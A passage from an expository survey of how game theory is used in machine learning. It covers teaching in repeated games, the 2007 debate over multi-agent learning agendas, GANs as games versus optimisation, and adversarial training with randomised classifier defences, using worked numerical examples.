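Now suppose the two play many rounds and the column player uses fictitious play. If a fraction $p$ of the row player's past moves were Up, the column player expects $1 - p$ from Left and $2p$ from Right, and so switches to Right once $p$ exceeds one third. A row player who has played Down ten times must then play Up six times before the column player switches. In each of those six rounds, the row player earns 1 instead of the 2 that Down would have earned. After the switch, Up earns 3 a round, one more than the row player was earning with Down. The row player therefore makes up the loss in six more rounds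 and gains an extra point in every round after that. The column player also gains from the change, earning 2 a round instead of 1.

Shoham and colleagues conclude that with several agents "one cannot separate learning from teaching". Their example also shows a weakness of regret as a measure. Once the column player has settled on Right, the best fixed strategy in hindsight is Down, which would have earned 4 a round. The successful teacher earns 3 by playing Up, and so has a regret of 1 per round. A no-regret learner must play Up in a vanishing share of rounds, and against this opponent it ends up earning 2 a round instead of 3. Regret is calculated with the opponent's moves held fixed, so it doesn't account for how they would have changed if the player had acted differently. For the same reason, no-regret play rules out lasting cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

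Teaching can also leave the pupil worse off. If the row player plays Up in slightly more than a third of the rounds and Down in the rest, the column player still chooses Right. The row player then averages nearly 3.67 a round, and the column player averages about 0.67, less than it gets at the equilibrium.

Two of the replies describe limits to teaching. Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, points out that teaching, unlike learning, requires another player who learns. If both players try to teach, they can get into trouble. Stone's example is two bullies playing Chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Fudenberg and Levine (2007), in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, consider a large population whose members meet at random. A player is unlikely to soon meet the same opponent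 again, or anyone who has met that opponent, so teaching an opponent benefits the teacher very little. Unless players are extremely patient, they do about as well by considering only the current round. Teaching therefore matters more between two firms that face each other every week than in a large anonymous market.

Shoham and colleagues also used rock-paper-scissors to question whether equilibrium is good advice for a player. The winner of a 495-person championship in Toronto in October 2005 said that he read his opponents' minds and didn't believe in planning throws before meeting them. The equilibrium mixture only breaks even on average, so it is a poor strategy for winning a tournament. Fudenberg and Levine replied that there is no reason to expect a tournament's winner to be playing an equilibrium strategy. For them the relevant question is whether the population as a whole resembles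 an equilibrium, which it does if no strategy would on average beat the mix of strategies that people actually use. Both points can be correct, because an entrant's question about how to win and an economist's question about what a crowd of entrants will do belong to different agendas.

### Who accepted the division

In *Agendas for Multi-Agent Learning* (2006), Geoffrey Gordon, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, accepted all five agendas and added two, modelling and design. Both cover decisions that someone has to make before any agent starts learning. Modelling means deciding what to leave out. For example, a team of robots playing Capture the Flag could reason about the torque on every motor or about behaviours such as "patrol" and "chase". The detailed description is more accurate, but Gordon expected a team using the simpler one to play better, because the computers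 and algorithms of the time couldn't handle the detail.

Design means changing the game. The developer could give the robots radios or signal lights, tell them in advance how to settle disputes, or let them make binding contracts. Gordon also noted that success is hard to judge, because bad play may be the fault of the design or of the learning algorithm, and one trial can't separate the two. He suggested judging a design by what it guarantees for a class of learners. In a repeated game, for example, any no-regret learner earns on average at least about as much as it could guarantee itself against the worst opponent. If the designer makes that guaranteed amount high for every player, the design works for every combination of no-regret learners.

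Others accepted the list with smaller changes. Sandholm (2007), in *Perspectives on multiagent learning*, offered "a slight refinement" and warned that people could do senseless work even within a sensible agenda. He noted that, for the computational agenda, direct algorithms are often more efficient than learning, and that learning is most useful when the rules of the game are unknown or no direct algorithm exists. Erev and Roth (2007) worked within the descriptive agenda, using simple models of how people learn in the laboratory.

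Fudenberg and Levine found the five categories useful but thought description and prediction mattered most for economists. They had little use for the normative agenda, because it assumes that the learning rules are already in equilibrium, while economists want to know whether learners will reach an equilibrium at all. They also thought that work in one category could inform work in another. People have had a long time to develop ways of playing games, so a rule that would be good advice may also describe what they do. Their own search for no-regret rules suggested to them that a smoothed version of fictitious play would predict behaviour better than the exact one.

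In *What evolutionary game theory tells us about multiagent learning* (2007), Karl Tuyls and Simon Parsons objected to sorting work into separate agendas. They agreed that the agendas exist and that authors should be clear about their aims, but compared the field to a lamb stew in which every ingredient has taken on the flavour of the others. Their method, evolutionary game theory, follows a population in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. They described an analysis of two auction formats in which traders could follow a model of human bidding, use an automated strategy, or bid their true values. Starting from an even split between human-like and automated bidding, the population became fully automated in one format and fully human-like in the other. The analysis computes a property of each game, describes what traders with limited reasoning might do, and helps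 a designer choose between the formats.

Tuyls and Parsons also merged the two prescriptive agendas. In their example, taken from earlier work on negotiation, parents in a suburb each care only about getting their own children to school quickly, but they may share the driving because it saves everyone time. The result looks like coordinated control, although the parents have no team payoff. So we can't always tell in advance whether a problem is cooperative.

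Stone's disagreement goes further. He shared the aim of clarifying the field's goals, but thought the article described too much of the field in the language of games. In simulated robot soccer, each player has 10 teammates and 11 opponents and must make decisions ten times a second with incomplete information. Stone argued that modelling this as a game did little to solve it, since no method of the time was likely to find an equilibrium. His own soccer programs learned how and where to pass without any explicit model of what opponents would do. He counted auctions, a celebrated success of game theory, as partly a failure, because designers had simplified the real situation and bidders had exploited the resulting rules.

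The disputes were mostly about how sharp and complete the division was. Fudenberg and Levine, and Tuyls and Parsons, explicitly agreed that it is pointless to prove convergence for arbitrary learning rules. Tuyls and Stone later brought several approaches together in one framework, in *Multiagent Learning Paradigms*, so researchers can accept that a field has several questions and still look for common structure. Someone who sees a single programme can reasonably say that multiplicative weights is the same algorithm whether it computes an equilibrium or advises a player. The several-programmes view is compatible with this, because it needs only the weaker claim that success at the first task doesn't establish success at the second. The game of Up and Down supports that claim.

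### Three grades of correspondence

In the monograph *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) examines the supposed mathematical links between game theory and reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. A Markov decision process is the standard model of a single such agent. In each state, the agent picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. For each link, Garrido-Merchán asks whether one can translate between the game-theory and reinforcement-learning models while preserving the value of every combination of strategies, and therefore the set of solutions. He sorts the links into three grades.

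In a definitional identity, both fields have defined the same thing under different names. For example, when the members of a team share a reward but each see only part of the situation, game theorists call the problem a partially observable stochastic game with common payoffs, and planning researchers call it a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. The two definitions have the same components, so their equivalence needs no proof.

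In an exact reduction, a theorem connects two different models. One can turn the team's problem into a Markov decision process for a single imaginary planner, who gives each member a rule specifying an action for each possible observation. The planner's state is a probability distribution over what may have happened so far. The best achievable value is the same in both versions, but the planner has far more options. For a team member with 3 actions and 10 possible observations, the planner chooses among $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ rules.

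In a structural analogy, two models look alike, but translating one into the other fails in general. For example, developers often train one agent among several by treating the others as part of its environment, as if it faced an ordinary Markov decision process. This is correct if the others have stopped learning, but while they are still learning the environment keeps changing, and the usual reasons to expect convergence no longer apply.

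Garrido-Merchán concludes that a large part of the relationship consists of identities, another substantial part consists of exact reductions, and only a small remainder is analogy. This supports the one-programme view more than the 2007 debate did. But the remainder includes the use of Nash equilibrium as a general goal for learning, and he writes that the critique of this use by Shoham and colleagues "remains unanswered". Equilibria can be numerous, as in Hi-lo, or bad, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and learners need not coordinate on any particular one. In a broad class of learning rules where players don't know each other's payoffs, no rule converges to equilibrium in every game. Designers also usually want something other than equilibrium, such as welfare, fairness or robustness.

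His remedy, which is close to the one from 2007, is to state the target and then choose a measure that fits it. He illustrates this with a fleet of warehouse robots. As long as a central scheduler observes everything and directs every robot, the fleet is a single-agent problem, and a multi-agent method would only make it harder. If the network becomes unreliable and each robot has only its own sensors, the same robots with the same shared reward must coordinate without the scheduler, which is a different problem and needs a different test. A suitable test is to pair robots from separate training runs, because robots that trained together may have developed conventions that don't work with other robots.

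### Sorting the eight uses

Shoham and colleagues wrote about agents that learn to play games, but several of the eight uses in the opening table are of a different kind. In *Game Theoretic Learning for Networked Control Systems*, the control engineer Jeff Shamma (2009) separates problems where the players, their choices and their preferences are "inherited", such as traffic and voting, from problems where an engineer has "designed" all three, such as routing data or steering teams of vehicles. The table applies this distinction to the payoffs.

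| Use | Where the payoffs come from | Agenda | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative adversarial networks | The developer writes them | Design | Whether the samples resemble real data |
| Training against input attacks | The developer writes them for training; real attackers have their own | Design in training; prescriptive, non-cooperative in use | Accuracy under attack |
| Self-play in real games | The rules of the game | Computational; prescriptive, non-cooperative | Low exploitability; wins against actual opponents |
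| Mixed-interest multi-agent learning | The interests of the parties involved | Prescriptive, non-cooperative; descriptive if people take part | Reward among the agents that one is likely to meet |
| Preference training | The developer builds them from human judgments | Design | Whether people prefer the answers |
| Debate and proof games | The developer writes them | Design | Whether the judge reaches correct verdicts |
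| Strategic classification | People's own interests and the institution's rule | Descriptive for people's responses; design for the rule | Accuracy after people have adapted |
| Feature attribution | The analyst decides what a group of features is worth | None of the seven | Whether the shares help to explain the model |

Self-play fits the original five agendas best. Poker has fixed rules and real opponents, so researchers can measure both how close a program is to equilibrium and how much it wins. Mixed-interest learning fits too, although the right agenda depends on whether the other agents are people, other companies' programs or members of the same team. Feature attribution fits none of the five agendas or Gordon's two additions, because it doesn't involve agents learning to play a game.

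Most of the remaining uses fall under Gordon's heading of design, which covers two rather different situations. In strategic classification, people respond to the rule as they like. The institution's task resembles what economists call mechanism design. As Tuyls and Parsons describe it, the designer looks for rules that lead to good results however the participants make their decisions. Debate is similar to the extent that debaters can find arguments the designer didn't foresee.

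In generative adversarial networks and preference training, the developer also controls how the players learn. *Game Theoretic Learning for Distributed Autonomous Systems*, another set of slides on the engineering approach, calls such players "programmable components" and requires the engineer to specify the learning algorithm along with the players, actions and payoffs. It equates the prescriptive agenda with "distributed robust optimization", which the engineer chooses to treat as a game. Unlike a losing poker player, a developer who dislikes the result can change the payoffs, or even choose the update rule first and find payoffs to match, as Gemp and colleagues did for principal components.

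## The case that the game only re-describes optimisation: generative adversarial networks

When a developer writes the payoffs and also controls how both sides learn, it's reasonable to ask whether describing the system as a game adds anything. The optimisation view suggests testing this by removing the words "player", "payoff" and "equilibrium" from the description and checking whether it has lost anything someone would need to build the system or predict its behaviour.

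Dropping the game description would be a serious loss for poker, because how good a poker strategy is depends on what an opponent can do. Nothing would be lost by dropping the game that Wang and colleagues used to derive gradient descent, since people minimise convex functions without it.

The answer also depends on what counts as optimisation. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, sorts 30 applications by the type of optimisation problem they pose, and lists generative adversarial networks (GANs) under min-max problems. But Dong deliberately widens the field to include games, and recommends min-max models for cases with "genuinely opposed players". Under this definition every zero-sum game is an optimisation problem, so it is trivially true that training a GAN is optimisation. A narrower and more interesting claim is that training lowers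 a single function that the developer could in principle have written down in advance.

Most support for the narrower version has come from work on GANs. According to *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs* (2018), many developments treat GAN training as an approximate way of minimising a particular measure of the difference between real and generated data. Florian Schäfer wrote in a blog post, *How do GANs generate?* (2020), that most work on GANs adopts this reading, though he rejects it. Abernethy makes a similar point about convex functions, describing games as a trick for solving certain optimisation problems. Neither these works nor Dong's survey extends the claim to all eight uses.

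### The objective and the best discriminator

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method. A generator network $G$ turns random noise $z$ into a sample, such as an image. A discriminator network $D$ receives a sample and outputs the probability that it came from the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the two to counterfeiters and police. The objective is

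$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))],$$

where $p$ is the distribution of real data and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The first term rises when the discriminator gives real samples high probabilities, and the second rises when it gives generated samples low ones. Training uses gradient descent-ascent, with the two networks taking turns.

Now hold the generator fixed and write $q$ for the distribution of its samples. Each possible sample $x$ contributes

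$$p(x)\log D(x) + q(x)\log(1 - D(x))$$

to the objective. If the discriminator can be any function, we can choose its output separately for each $x$. The derivative with respect to $D(x)$ is $p(x)/D(x) - q(x)/(1 - D(x))$, which is zero at

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x) + q(x)}.$$

To see what this leaves for the generator, let $m = (p + q)/2$ be the average of the two distributions. Then $D^* = p/(2m)$ and $1 - D^* = q/(2m)$. The two factors of 2 together contribute $-\log 4$, so the objective becomes

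$$-\log 4 + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m) = -\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JS}(p, q).$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(p/m)$ over samples from $p$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, $\mathrm{JS}(p, q)$, is the mean of the two KL terms. It is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are equal, and it reaches its maximum of $\log 2$, about 0.693, when they don't overlap. If the discriminator is always the best possible one, the generator is therefore minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence between real and generated data.

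Suppose the data have only two possible values, which occur equally often, and the generator produces the first value 90% of the time.

| | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|
| Real data, $p$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Generator, $q$ | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Average, $m$ | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Best discriminator output, $p/(p+q)$ | 0.357 | 0.833 |
| Ratio $p/q$ | 0.556 | 5 |

The divergence is about 0.102 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and the objective is $-1.386 + 0.203 = -1.183$. If the generator moves to (0.7, 0.3), the divergence falls to 0.021. At (0.5, 0.5), the divergence is zero, the objective is −1.386, and the best discriminator outputs one half for both values.

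This equivalence holds only if the discriminator is re-optimised as the generator changes. If its outputs stayed at 0.357 and 0.833, the generator's best response would be to produce only the second value, which overshoots its target probability. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that $q$ converges to $p$ if the generator's distribution changes in small steps and the discriminator reaches its optimum after each one. In practice, training adjusts the generator network's weights, not its distribution directly. Training the discriminator to its optimum at every step would also take too much computation and overfit a finite dataset.

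### Density ratios instead of players

*Learning in Implicit Generative Models* (Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan, 2016) derives the same objective without any players. It starts from a problem familiar to statisticians in ecology and climate science, who often have a simulator that produces data but can't calculate the probability of a given observation under it. They can still fit the simulator by repeatedly comparing its output with real data and adjusting it to reduce the difference.

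A useful way to compare the simulation with reality is the density ratio $p/q$, which is how much more common each outcome is in reality than in the simulation. A classifier trained on equal amounts of real and simulated data can estimate it, because by Bayes' rule $p/q = D/(1 - D)$. In the table, $0.357/0.643$ gives 0.556 and $0.833/0.167$ gives 5. Radford Neal explored this use of classifiers for high-energy physics in 2008, six years before GANs. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan write one loss for making the comparison and another for adjusting the simulation, and arrive at exactly the objective of Goodfellow and colleagues.

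Other comparisons don't need a second network. In moment matching, the developer chooses some statistics and minimises the squared difference between their averages in the real and generated data. For certain families of statistics, this difference has a closed formula, so fitting the generator becomes ordinary minimisation. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan note that this method takes more computation than training a classifier and may need larger batches of data.

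People can therefore build a GAN, or something that does the same job, without game theory. But the derivation doesn't fully establish the narrower optimisation view, because it leaves two losses that can't always be combined into one. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan note that any second loss that drives $q$ towards $p$ will do, and developers have long used this freedom. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognises generated samples, and the generator's original loss, $\log(1 - D)$, becomes nearly flat. For a sample that the discriminator rates 0.001, the slope with respect to the discriminator's raw score, before its conversion to a probability, has magnitude 0.001 for this loss and 0.999 for the alternative, $-\log D$.

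Goodfellow and colleagues recommended this alternative, the non-saturating loss, from the start. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains that with this loss the game is no longer zero-sum and no single value function describes it. He considered a game the most straightforward description because each network's loss depends on the other network's weights, which it cannot change. Letcher and colleagues call a pair of such losses a differentiable game, so the density-ratio account keeps most of the game's structure but gives it other names.

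### Where the divergence gives no direction

The second half of the test concerns prediction. If GANs work by minimising a divergence, the choice of divergence should affect the results. Goodfellow writes in the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* that he and many others once thought GANs produced sharp images because they minimised the Jensen–Shannon divergence, while rival methods produced blurry ones because they minimised a KL divergence. But GANs designed to minimise that same KL divergence also produced sharp images. GANs also often leave out whole categories of image that their networks could represent. Goodfellow attributes this to a defect in the training procedure, since the choice of divergence didn't explain it.

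The divergence account also predicts that GANs can't solve some problems. Suppose the real data lie on one line and the generated data on a parallel line. The two distributions don't overlap, so their Jensen–Shannon divergence is $\log 2$ however far apart the lines are. Moving the generator's line slightly closer doesn't change the divergence, so gradient descent on it makes no progress.

Fedus, Rosca and colleagues ran this experiment, which other researchers had proposed as a thought experiment, in *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017). They placed the data on a random line in a high-dimensional space and gave the generator its own line, whose position and direction it could adjust. The discriminator was a small network that took five training steps for each generator step. Over 200,000 generator steps, the generator's line moved onto the data.

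Fedus and colleagues also tested a popular penalty on the discriminator, which applies when the size of its gradient differs from 1. Other researchers had derived the penalty for Wasserstein GANs, which aim to minimise the earth mover's distance, a measure of how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. The penalty also made ordinary GANs more reliable, on the line problem and on three image datasets, although its original justification didn't apply to them. If the penalty improves a GAN's results, that is therefore only weak evidence that the earth mover's distance explains them.

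These experiments count against the idea that GAN training is gradient descent on the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They are less decisive against optimisation in general, because Fedus and colleagues used the non-saturating loss throughout, whereas the derivation above assumes the zero-sum one. A defender could say that training with a different loss minimises a different function, but would then have to identify that function. The fit to the line was also weaker in higher dimensions, and it worsened when the discriminator took 100 steps per generator step, even though the extra steps brought the discriminator closer to the optimum that the divergence account assumes. Fedus and colleagues still regarded a Nash equilibrium as the endpoint of training, and argued only that training can reach it without reducing a divergence at every step.

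### A discriminator that can always win

*Implicit competitive regularization in GANs* (Schäfer, Zheng and Anandkumar, 2019) makes the more fundamental objection that minimising the divergence can't explain why some generators produce better images than others. A training set contains finitely many images, while a generator usually produces a continuous range of them. An unrestricted discriminator can therefore output 1 on the exact training images and 0 everywhere else, making essentially no mistakes. The divergence is then $\log 2$ for every such generator, whatever the quality of its images.

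Real discriminators come close to this. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), Arjovsky and Bottou froze a generator and trained a discriminator against it from scratch. The discriminator sometimes reached perfect accuracy in fewer than 50 steps, even when the generator's samples were already very good.

One response is to require the discriminator to give similar images similar scores, as Wasserstein GANs do. This needs a definition of "similar", and most versions compare images pixel by pixel. That matches human vision poorly, because a warp that people barely notice can change many pixels. Schäfer and colleagues cite a model that approximated the earth mover's distance better than a standard Wasserstein GAN but produced worse-looking images.

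They conclude that the explanation must lie in the two networks learning at the same time. Their simplest example is

$$\min_x \max_y \; x^2 + 10xy + y^2.$$

For any fixed $x$, the maximiser can increase $y^2$ without limit, so gradient ascent on $y$ alone diverges. But if both players take gradient steps, with step size 0.09 for $x$ and 0.01 for $y$, then $x$ and $y$ spiral in to $(0, 0)$. Starting from $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, the first step raises $y$ to 1.02 and lowers $x$ to −0.9. With $x$ negative, the term $10xy$ falls as $y$ grows, and the next step brings $y$ back to 0.95. Schäfer and colleagues describe this as a counterattack by the minimiser.

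Convergence depends on the maximiser learning slowly. With both step sizes at 0.03, the players spiral outwards by about 4% per step. With the original sizes roughly reversed, at 0.01 for the minimiser and 0.09 for the maximiser, they do so by about 12%. Schäfer and colleagues infer that simultaneous training favours generators against which the discriminator improves slowly. They also hypothesise that discriminators learn to detect a flaw sooner if it is more visible to people. If so, the generators that training favours also produce realistic images.

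They tested parts of this account on real networks:

- They trained a GAN on handwritten digits until it produced good images, then froze the generator and continued to train the discriminator. Its loss quickly fell almost to zero, whereas it stayed fairly stable over the same number of steps when both networks kept learning.
- When they then let the generator train against the overtrained discriminator, the discriminator's loss rose sharply. Its advantage had depended on the generator standing still.
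- On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they stopped generators at different stages and trained a new discriminator against each. All the discriminators became nearly perfect, but they improved more slowly against generators with better images, as measured by a standard automatic score.
- They trained GANs with competitive gradient descent, in which each network's step takes into account the step the other is about to make. With a Wasserstein loss and no explicit restriction on the discriminator, this gave the highest image score of all the combinations they tried, although it needed much more computation than the fastest alternative.

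The first two results are good evidence that the networks stabilise each other. The link to image quality is less certain because it relies on a correlation from one dataset, and competitive gradient descent might improve images simply by making training more stable. The stability was also temporary, since the digit GAN would eventually have diverged even with both networks learning.

If Schäfer and colleagues are right, a description that replaces the discriminator with a fixed loss makes wrong predictions. Accurate predictions require two sets of weights, each following its own loss at its own speed, which supports describing GANs as games. But the result does not support the claim that GANs produce good images because they reach an equilibrium. In the small example, $y = 0$ is the worst possible reply to $x = 0$, so $(0, 0)$ is a stationary point but not a Nash equilibrium. The digit discriminator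 could also greatly improve its payoff by changing while the generator stayed fixed.

A supporter of the optimisation view could still avoid game-theoretic vocabulary. *Improved generator objectives for GANs* (2016) describes training as "two interacting systems", one of which finds a statistic that the other uses to bring the model closer to the data. Describing training this way loses no predictions, but it means giving up the claim that training minimises a single function. For GANs, then, the term "equilibrium" is easier to do without than the idea of two learners with different losses.

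### Adversarial losses after diffusion models

In 2019, when GANs were near their height, their main attraction was efficiency. *Open Questions about Generative Adversarial Networks* (Odena, 2019) reports that a rival type of model took two weeks to train on 40 graphics processors to generate human faces, while a GAN took four days on 8 processors and produced images with 16 times as many pixels. Diffusion models, which turn noise into an image by removing the noise in small steps, have since replaced GANs as the usual image generators. Research on GANs continues, for example in *Generalized Dual Discriminator GANs* (2025). *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) still teaches the divergence derivation, noting that it assumes an ideal discriminator.

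In 2025 and 2026, adversarial losses are most useful as parts of larger systems. Many image and video generators work on a compressed version of the picture, and developers often use a discriminator to help train the decoder that turns it back into pixels. Audio compression systems use discriminators in a similar way. Discriminators also help distil slow diffusion models into ones that need only one or a few steps.

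A decoder shows why the extra loss helps. Suppose compression has lost a fine detail, and a pixel is equally likely to have been black (0) or white (1). Guessing either colour gives an average squared error of 0.5, while grey (0.5) gives 0.25. Minimising squared error therefore produces grey, which looks like blur over a whole image. A discriminator trained on sharp originals can detect the blur and penalise it. Odena had suggested that GANs would suit tasks like this, where the result should look right to people.

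Developers usually add the squared error to the adversarial loss, with a weight that sets the discriminator's influence. The squared error is a fixed function that keeps the output close to the original, so minimising it is ordinary optimisation. The adversarial loss still changes as the discriminator learns.

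## Training against attacks: a worst case or an opponent

A change too slight for people to notice can make an accurate image classifier give the wrong answer, if someone designs it for that classifier. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. Adversarial training, the main defence, generates them during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. Its standard formulation comes from optimisation, although game theory would seem to fit this use better than it fits GANs, because some classifiers, such as malware detectors, have real opponents.

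### The worst small change

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat the problem as robust optimisation, a tradition that they trace back to the statistician Abraham Wald. They choose a network's weights $\theta$ to solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x, y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right].$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is its correct label, $L$ is the loss and $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. For colour photographs, the attacker can typically change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

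The inner maximum has no formula for a neural network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with a search. The search starts from a random allowed change, takes several small steps that raise the loss, and returns any value that exceeds the limit to that limit. The developer then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered inputs and repeats the procedure with new altered inputs. The worst change depends on the weights, but Danskin's theorem lets the developer ignore that dependence when computing the adjustment. If the search finds the exact maximum of a smooth function, a small step that lowers the loss at the worst input also lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks don't quite meet these conditions, but in the experiments the loss on altered inputs still fell steadily, and 100,000 searches from random starting points around the same image ended at very similar losses.

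The best network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered images and 45.8% of images altered by a 20-step search. On handwritten digits, accuracy was 98.8% for unaltered images and 89.3% against the strongest attack tested. Network size mattered a great deal, and some small networks trained against a strong attack gave every input the same label.

The narrower optimisation view fits adversarial training much better than it fits GANs. Every setting of the weights has one worst-case loss, so training lowers a single function that the developer defined in advance. The attacker is only a search that starts afresh each time, unlike a GAN's discriminator, which has its own weights that carry over from one step to the next.

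With a linear classifier, even the search is unnecessary. Such a classifier multiplies each input coordinate by a weight, adds the results and answers "positive" if the total is above zero. Take the weights $(2, -1)$ and a positive example at $(0.5, 0.2)$, for which the total is 0.8. An attacker who can change each coordinate by 0.1 does best to lower the first and raise the second. This gives $(0.4, 0.3)$ and a total of 0.5. The loss of 0.3 is $0.1 \times (2 + 1)$, and it is the same for every input. If $y$ is 1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones, the margin $y\,(w \cdot x)$ is above zero when the answer is right, and a budget of $\varepsilon$ per coordinate reduces it to

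$$y\,(w \cdot x) - \varepsilon\,(|w_1| + \dots + |w_d|).$$

A developer can put this expression in the loss. A penalty on large weights then replaces the opponent, and training becomes ordinary minimisation.

### What a randomised classifier gains

In Mądry and colleagues' formula, the defender commits first and the attacker moves second. Choosing moves at random removes the advantage of moving second in rock-paper-scissors, so it might help a defender too.

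*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three points on a line. Half the data are negative examples at 0, and the rest are positive examples, split equally between −1 and 1. The attacker can move any point by up to 1. One classifier labels a point positive only if it is to the left of −½, and the other only if it is to the right of ½. The attacker moves all the positive examples to 0, where both classifiers get them wrong, and must then choose where to move the negative ones. The table gives the resulting error rates.

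| | Negatives go to −1 | Negatives go to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Left-hand classifier | 1 | ½ |
| Right-hand classifier | ½ | 1 |

An attacker who knows which classifier is in use can make it wrong every time. If the defender tosses a coin to choose between two classifiers for each input, either attack produces errors ¾ of the time. If the attacker also tosses a coin, the defender can't do better by choosing between the two classifiers differently, so this is a mixed equilibrium. However, the gain from randomizing depends on which classifiers the defender has. One that always answered "negative" would be wrong only half the time, whatever the attacker did.

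Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, had already shown that a broad range of two-label problems has no equilibrium in pure strategies if the attacker is penalised even slightly for changing inputs. Such an attacker alters only inputs close enough to the classifier's boundary to push across it. This leaves a strip beside the boundary with no inputs from one class, so the defender's best response is to relabel the strip, and the old attack is then no longer the best one. Without the penalty, a trivial equilibrium can exist in which the attacker pushes every point towards the boundary, even those that can't reach it, and the defender has no reason to respond. With the penalty, Pinot and colleagues prove that any single classifier does worse than some mixture of itself and the best response to the attack on it.

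Meunier and colleagues let the attacker randomise too. They prove that, for bounded losses that meet a mild continuity condition, the error each side can guarantee then doesn't depend on who plays first, and approximate mixed equilibria always exist. The attacker may know the probabilities with which the defender draws each classifier, but not which one the defender has drawn. An attacker who knows these probabilities doesn't need to randomise, because some fixed change to each input is always a best response.

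In practice the gains from randomising have been small or illusory. In Meunier and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, mixtures of networks beat a single adversarially trained network by just over one percentage point, and a mixture of four took about twelve times as long to train. Pinot and colleagues reported a much larger gain, from 42% to 55% accuracy under attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, rebuilt this defence and found that the attack had been too weak. It followed the average loss of the two networks, which can lead to a change that fools neither, even if other allowed changes would fool one of them. With one type of network, the mixture scored 61.1% against the old attack but only 40.7% against one designed for mixtures, which is lower than the 45.7% scored by a single adversarially trained network.

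A later theorem, in Dbouk and Shanbhag's *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), shows exactly when mixing two classifiers helps. The classifiers have error rates $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ under attack, and $p$ is the share of inputs on which an attacker can fool either classifier but can't fool both with the same change. Mixing helps only if $p$ is larger than the difference between $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$. The best mixture is then always half and half, with an error rate of $(\eta_1 + \eta_2 - p)/2$. For example, if the error rates are 50% and 54% and $p$ is 10%, the mixture's error rate is 47%.

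In the defence proposed by Pinot and colleagues, an attacker could fool the second network on every input, so $\eta_2$ was 1. Since $p$ can't exceed $\eta_1$, an even mixture is wrong at least half the time under the best attack, and the first network alone was wrong 58% of the time. No mixture of the two could therefore have reached the reported 55% accuracy under that attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag add that $p$ is usually small in practice, because a change that fools one network often fools another.

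Even where a mixture helps, the defender may not need to keep drawing classifiers at random. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes a way to draw them once, in advance, and take their majority vote. With enough draws, the vote's error under attack is provably close to that of the original mixture, and the number of draws needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of options the attacker has. The vote takes more computation per input, since every classifier has to run.

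### Taking turns

Adversarial training alternates between finding an attack and improving the classifier, so it resembles a game in which two players take turns choosing their best response to each other. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proves that this alternation can fail to converge even if a good equilibrium exists.

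The classifier is linear, and some of its features are so weak that the attacker can reverse their correlation with the label. Suppose a feature averages 0.01 in positive examples and −0.01 in negative ones, and the attacker can shift it by 0.02. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker shifts the averages to −0.01 and 0.01. A classifier fitted to the shifted data gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker's best response is then to shift the original data the other way, to 0.03 and −0.03, and the next classifier gives the feature a positive weight again.

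At equilibrium, the attacker shifts the feature by only 0.01, so that it averages zero in both classes. The feature is then useless, so the classifier ignores it and the attacker would gain nothing from any other shift. Balcan and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of this game has the same classifier, which relies only on features that the attacker can't reverse.

They tested this on artificial data with one reliable feature, which was right 70% of the time, and about 2,000 weak ones. Alternating training produced a classifier that was always right on unaltered data and never withstood an attack. Minimising a loss that included the formula for the worst change instead gave 70% accuracy with or without an attack. The formula works because it accounts for how the attack changes with the weights, whereas alternating training fits each classifier to an attack on the previous one.

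The usual training procedure for neural networks lies in between, because it makes a new attack after every small adjustment. In an experiment on telling handwritten zeros from ones, alternating training with one gradient step per round was about as robust as the formula. A second step before the next attack lowered accuracy under attack by about 10 points, and a third by almost 20. The theorem is therefore a stronger objection to fully solving each side's problem in turn than to adversarial training as developers practise it.

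### Different losses for the two sides

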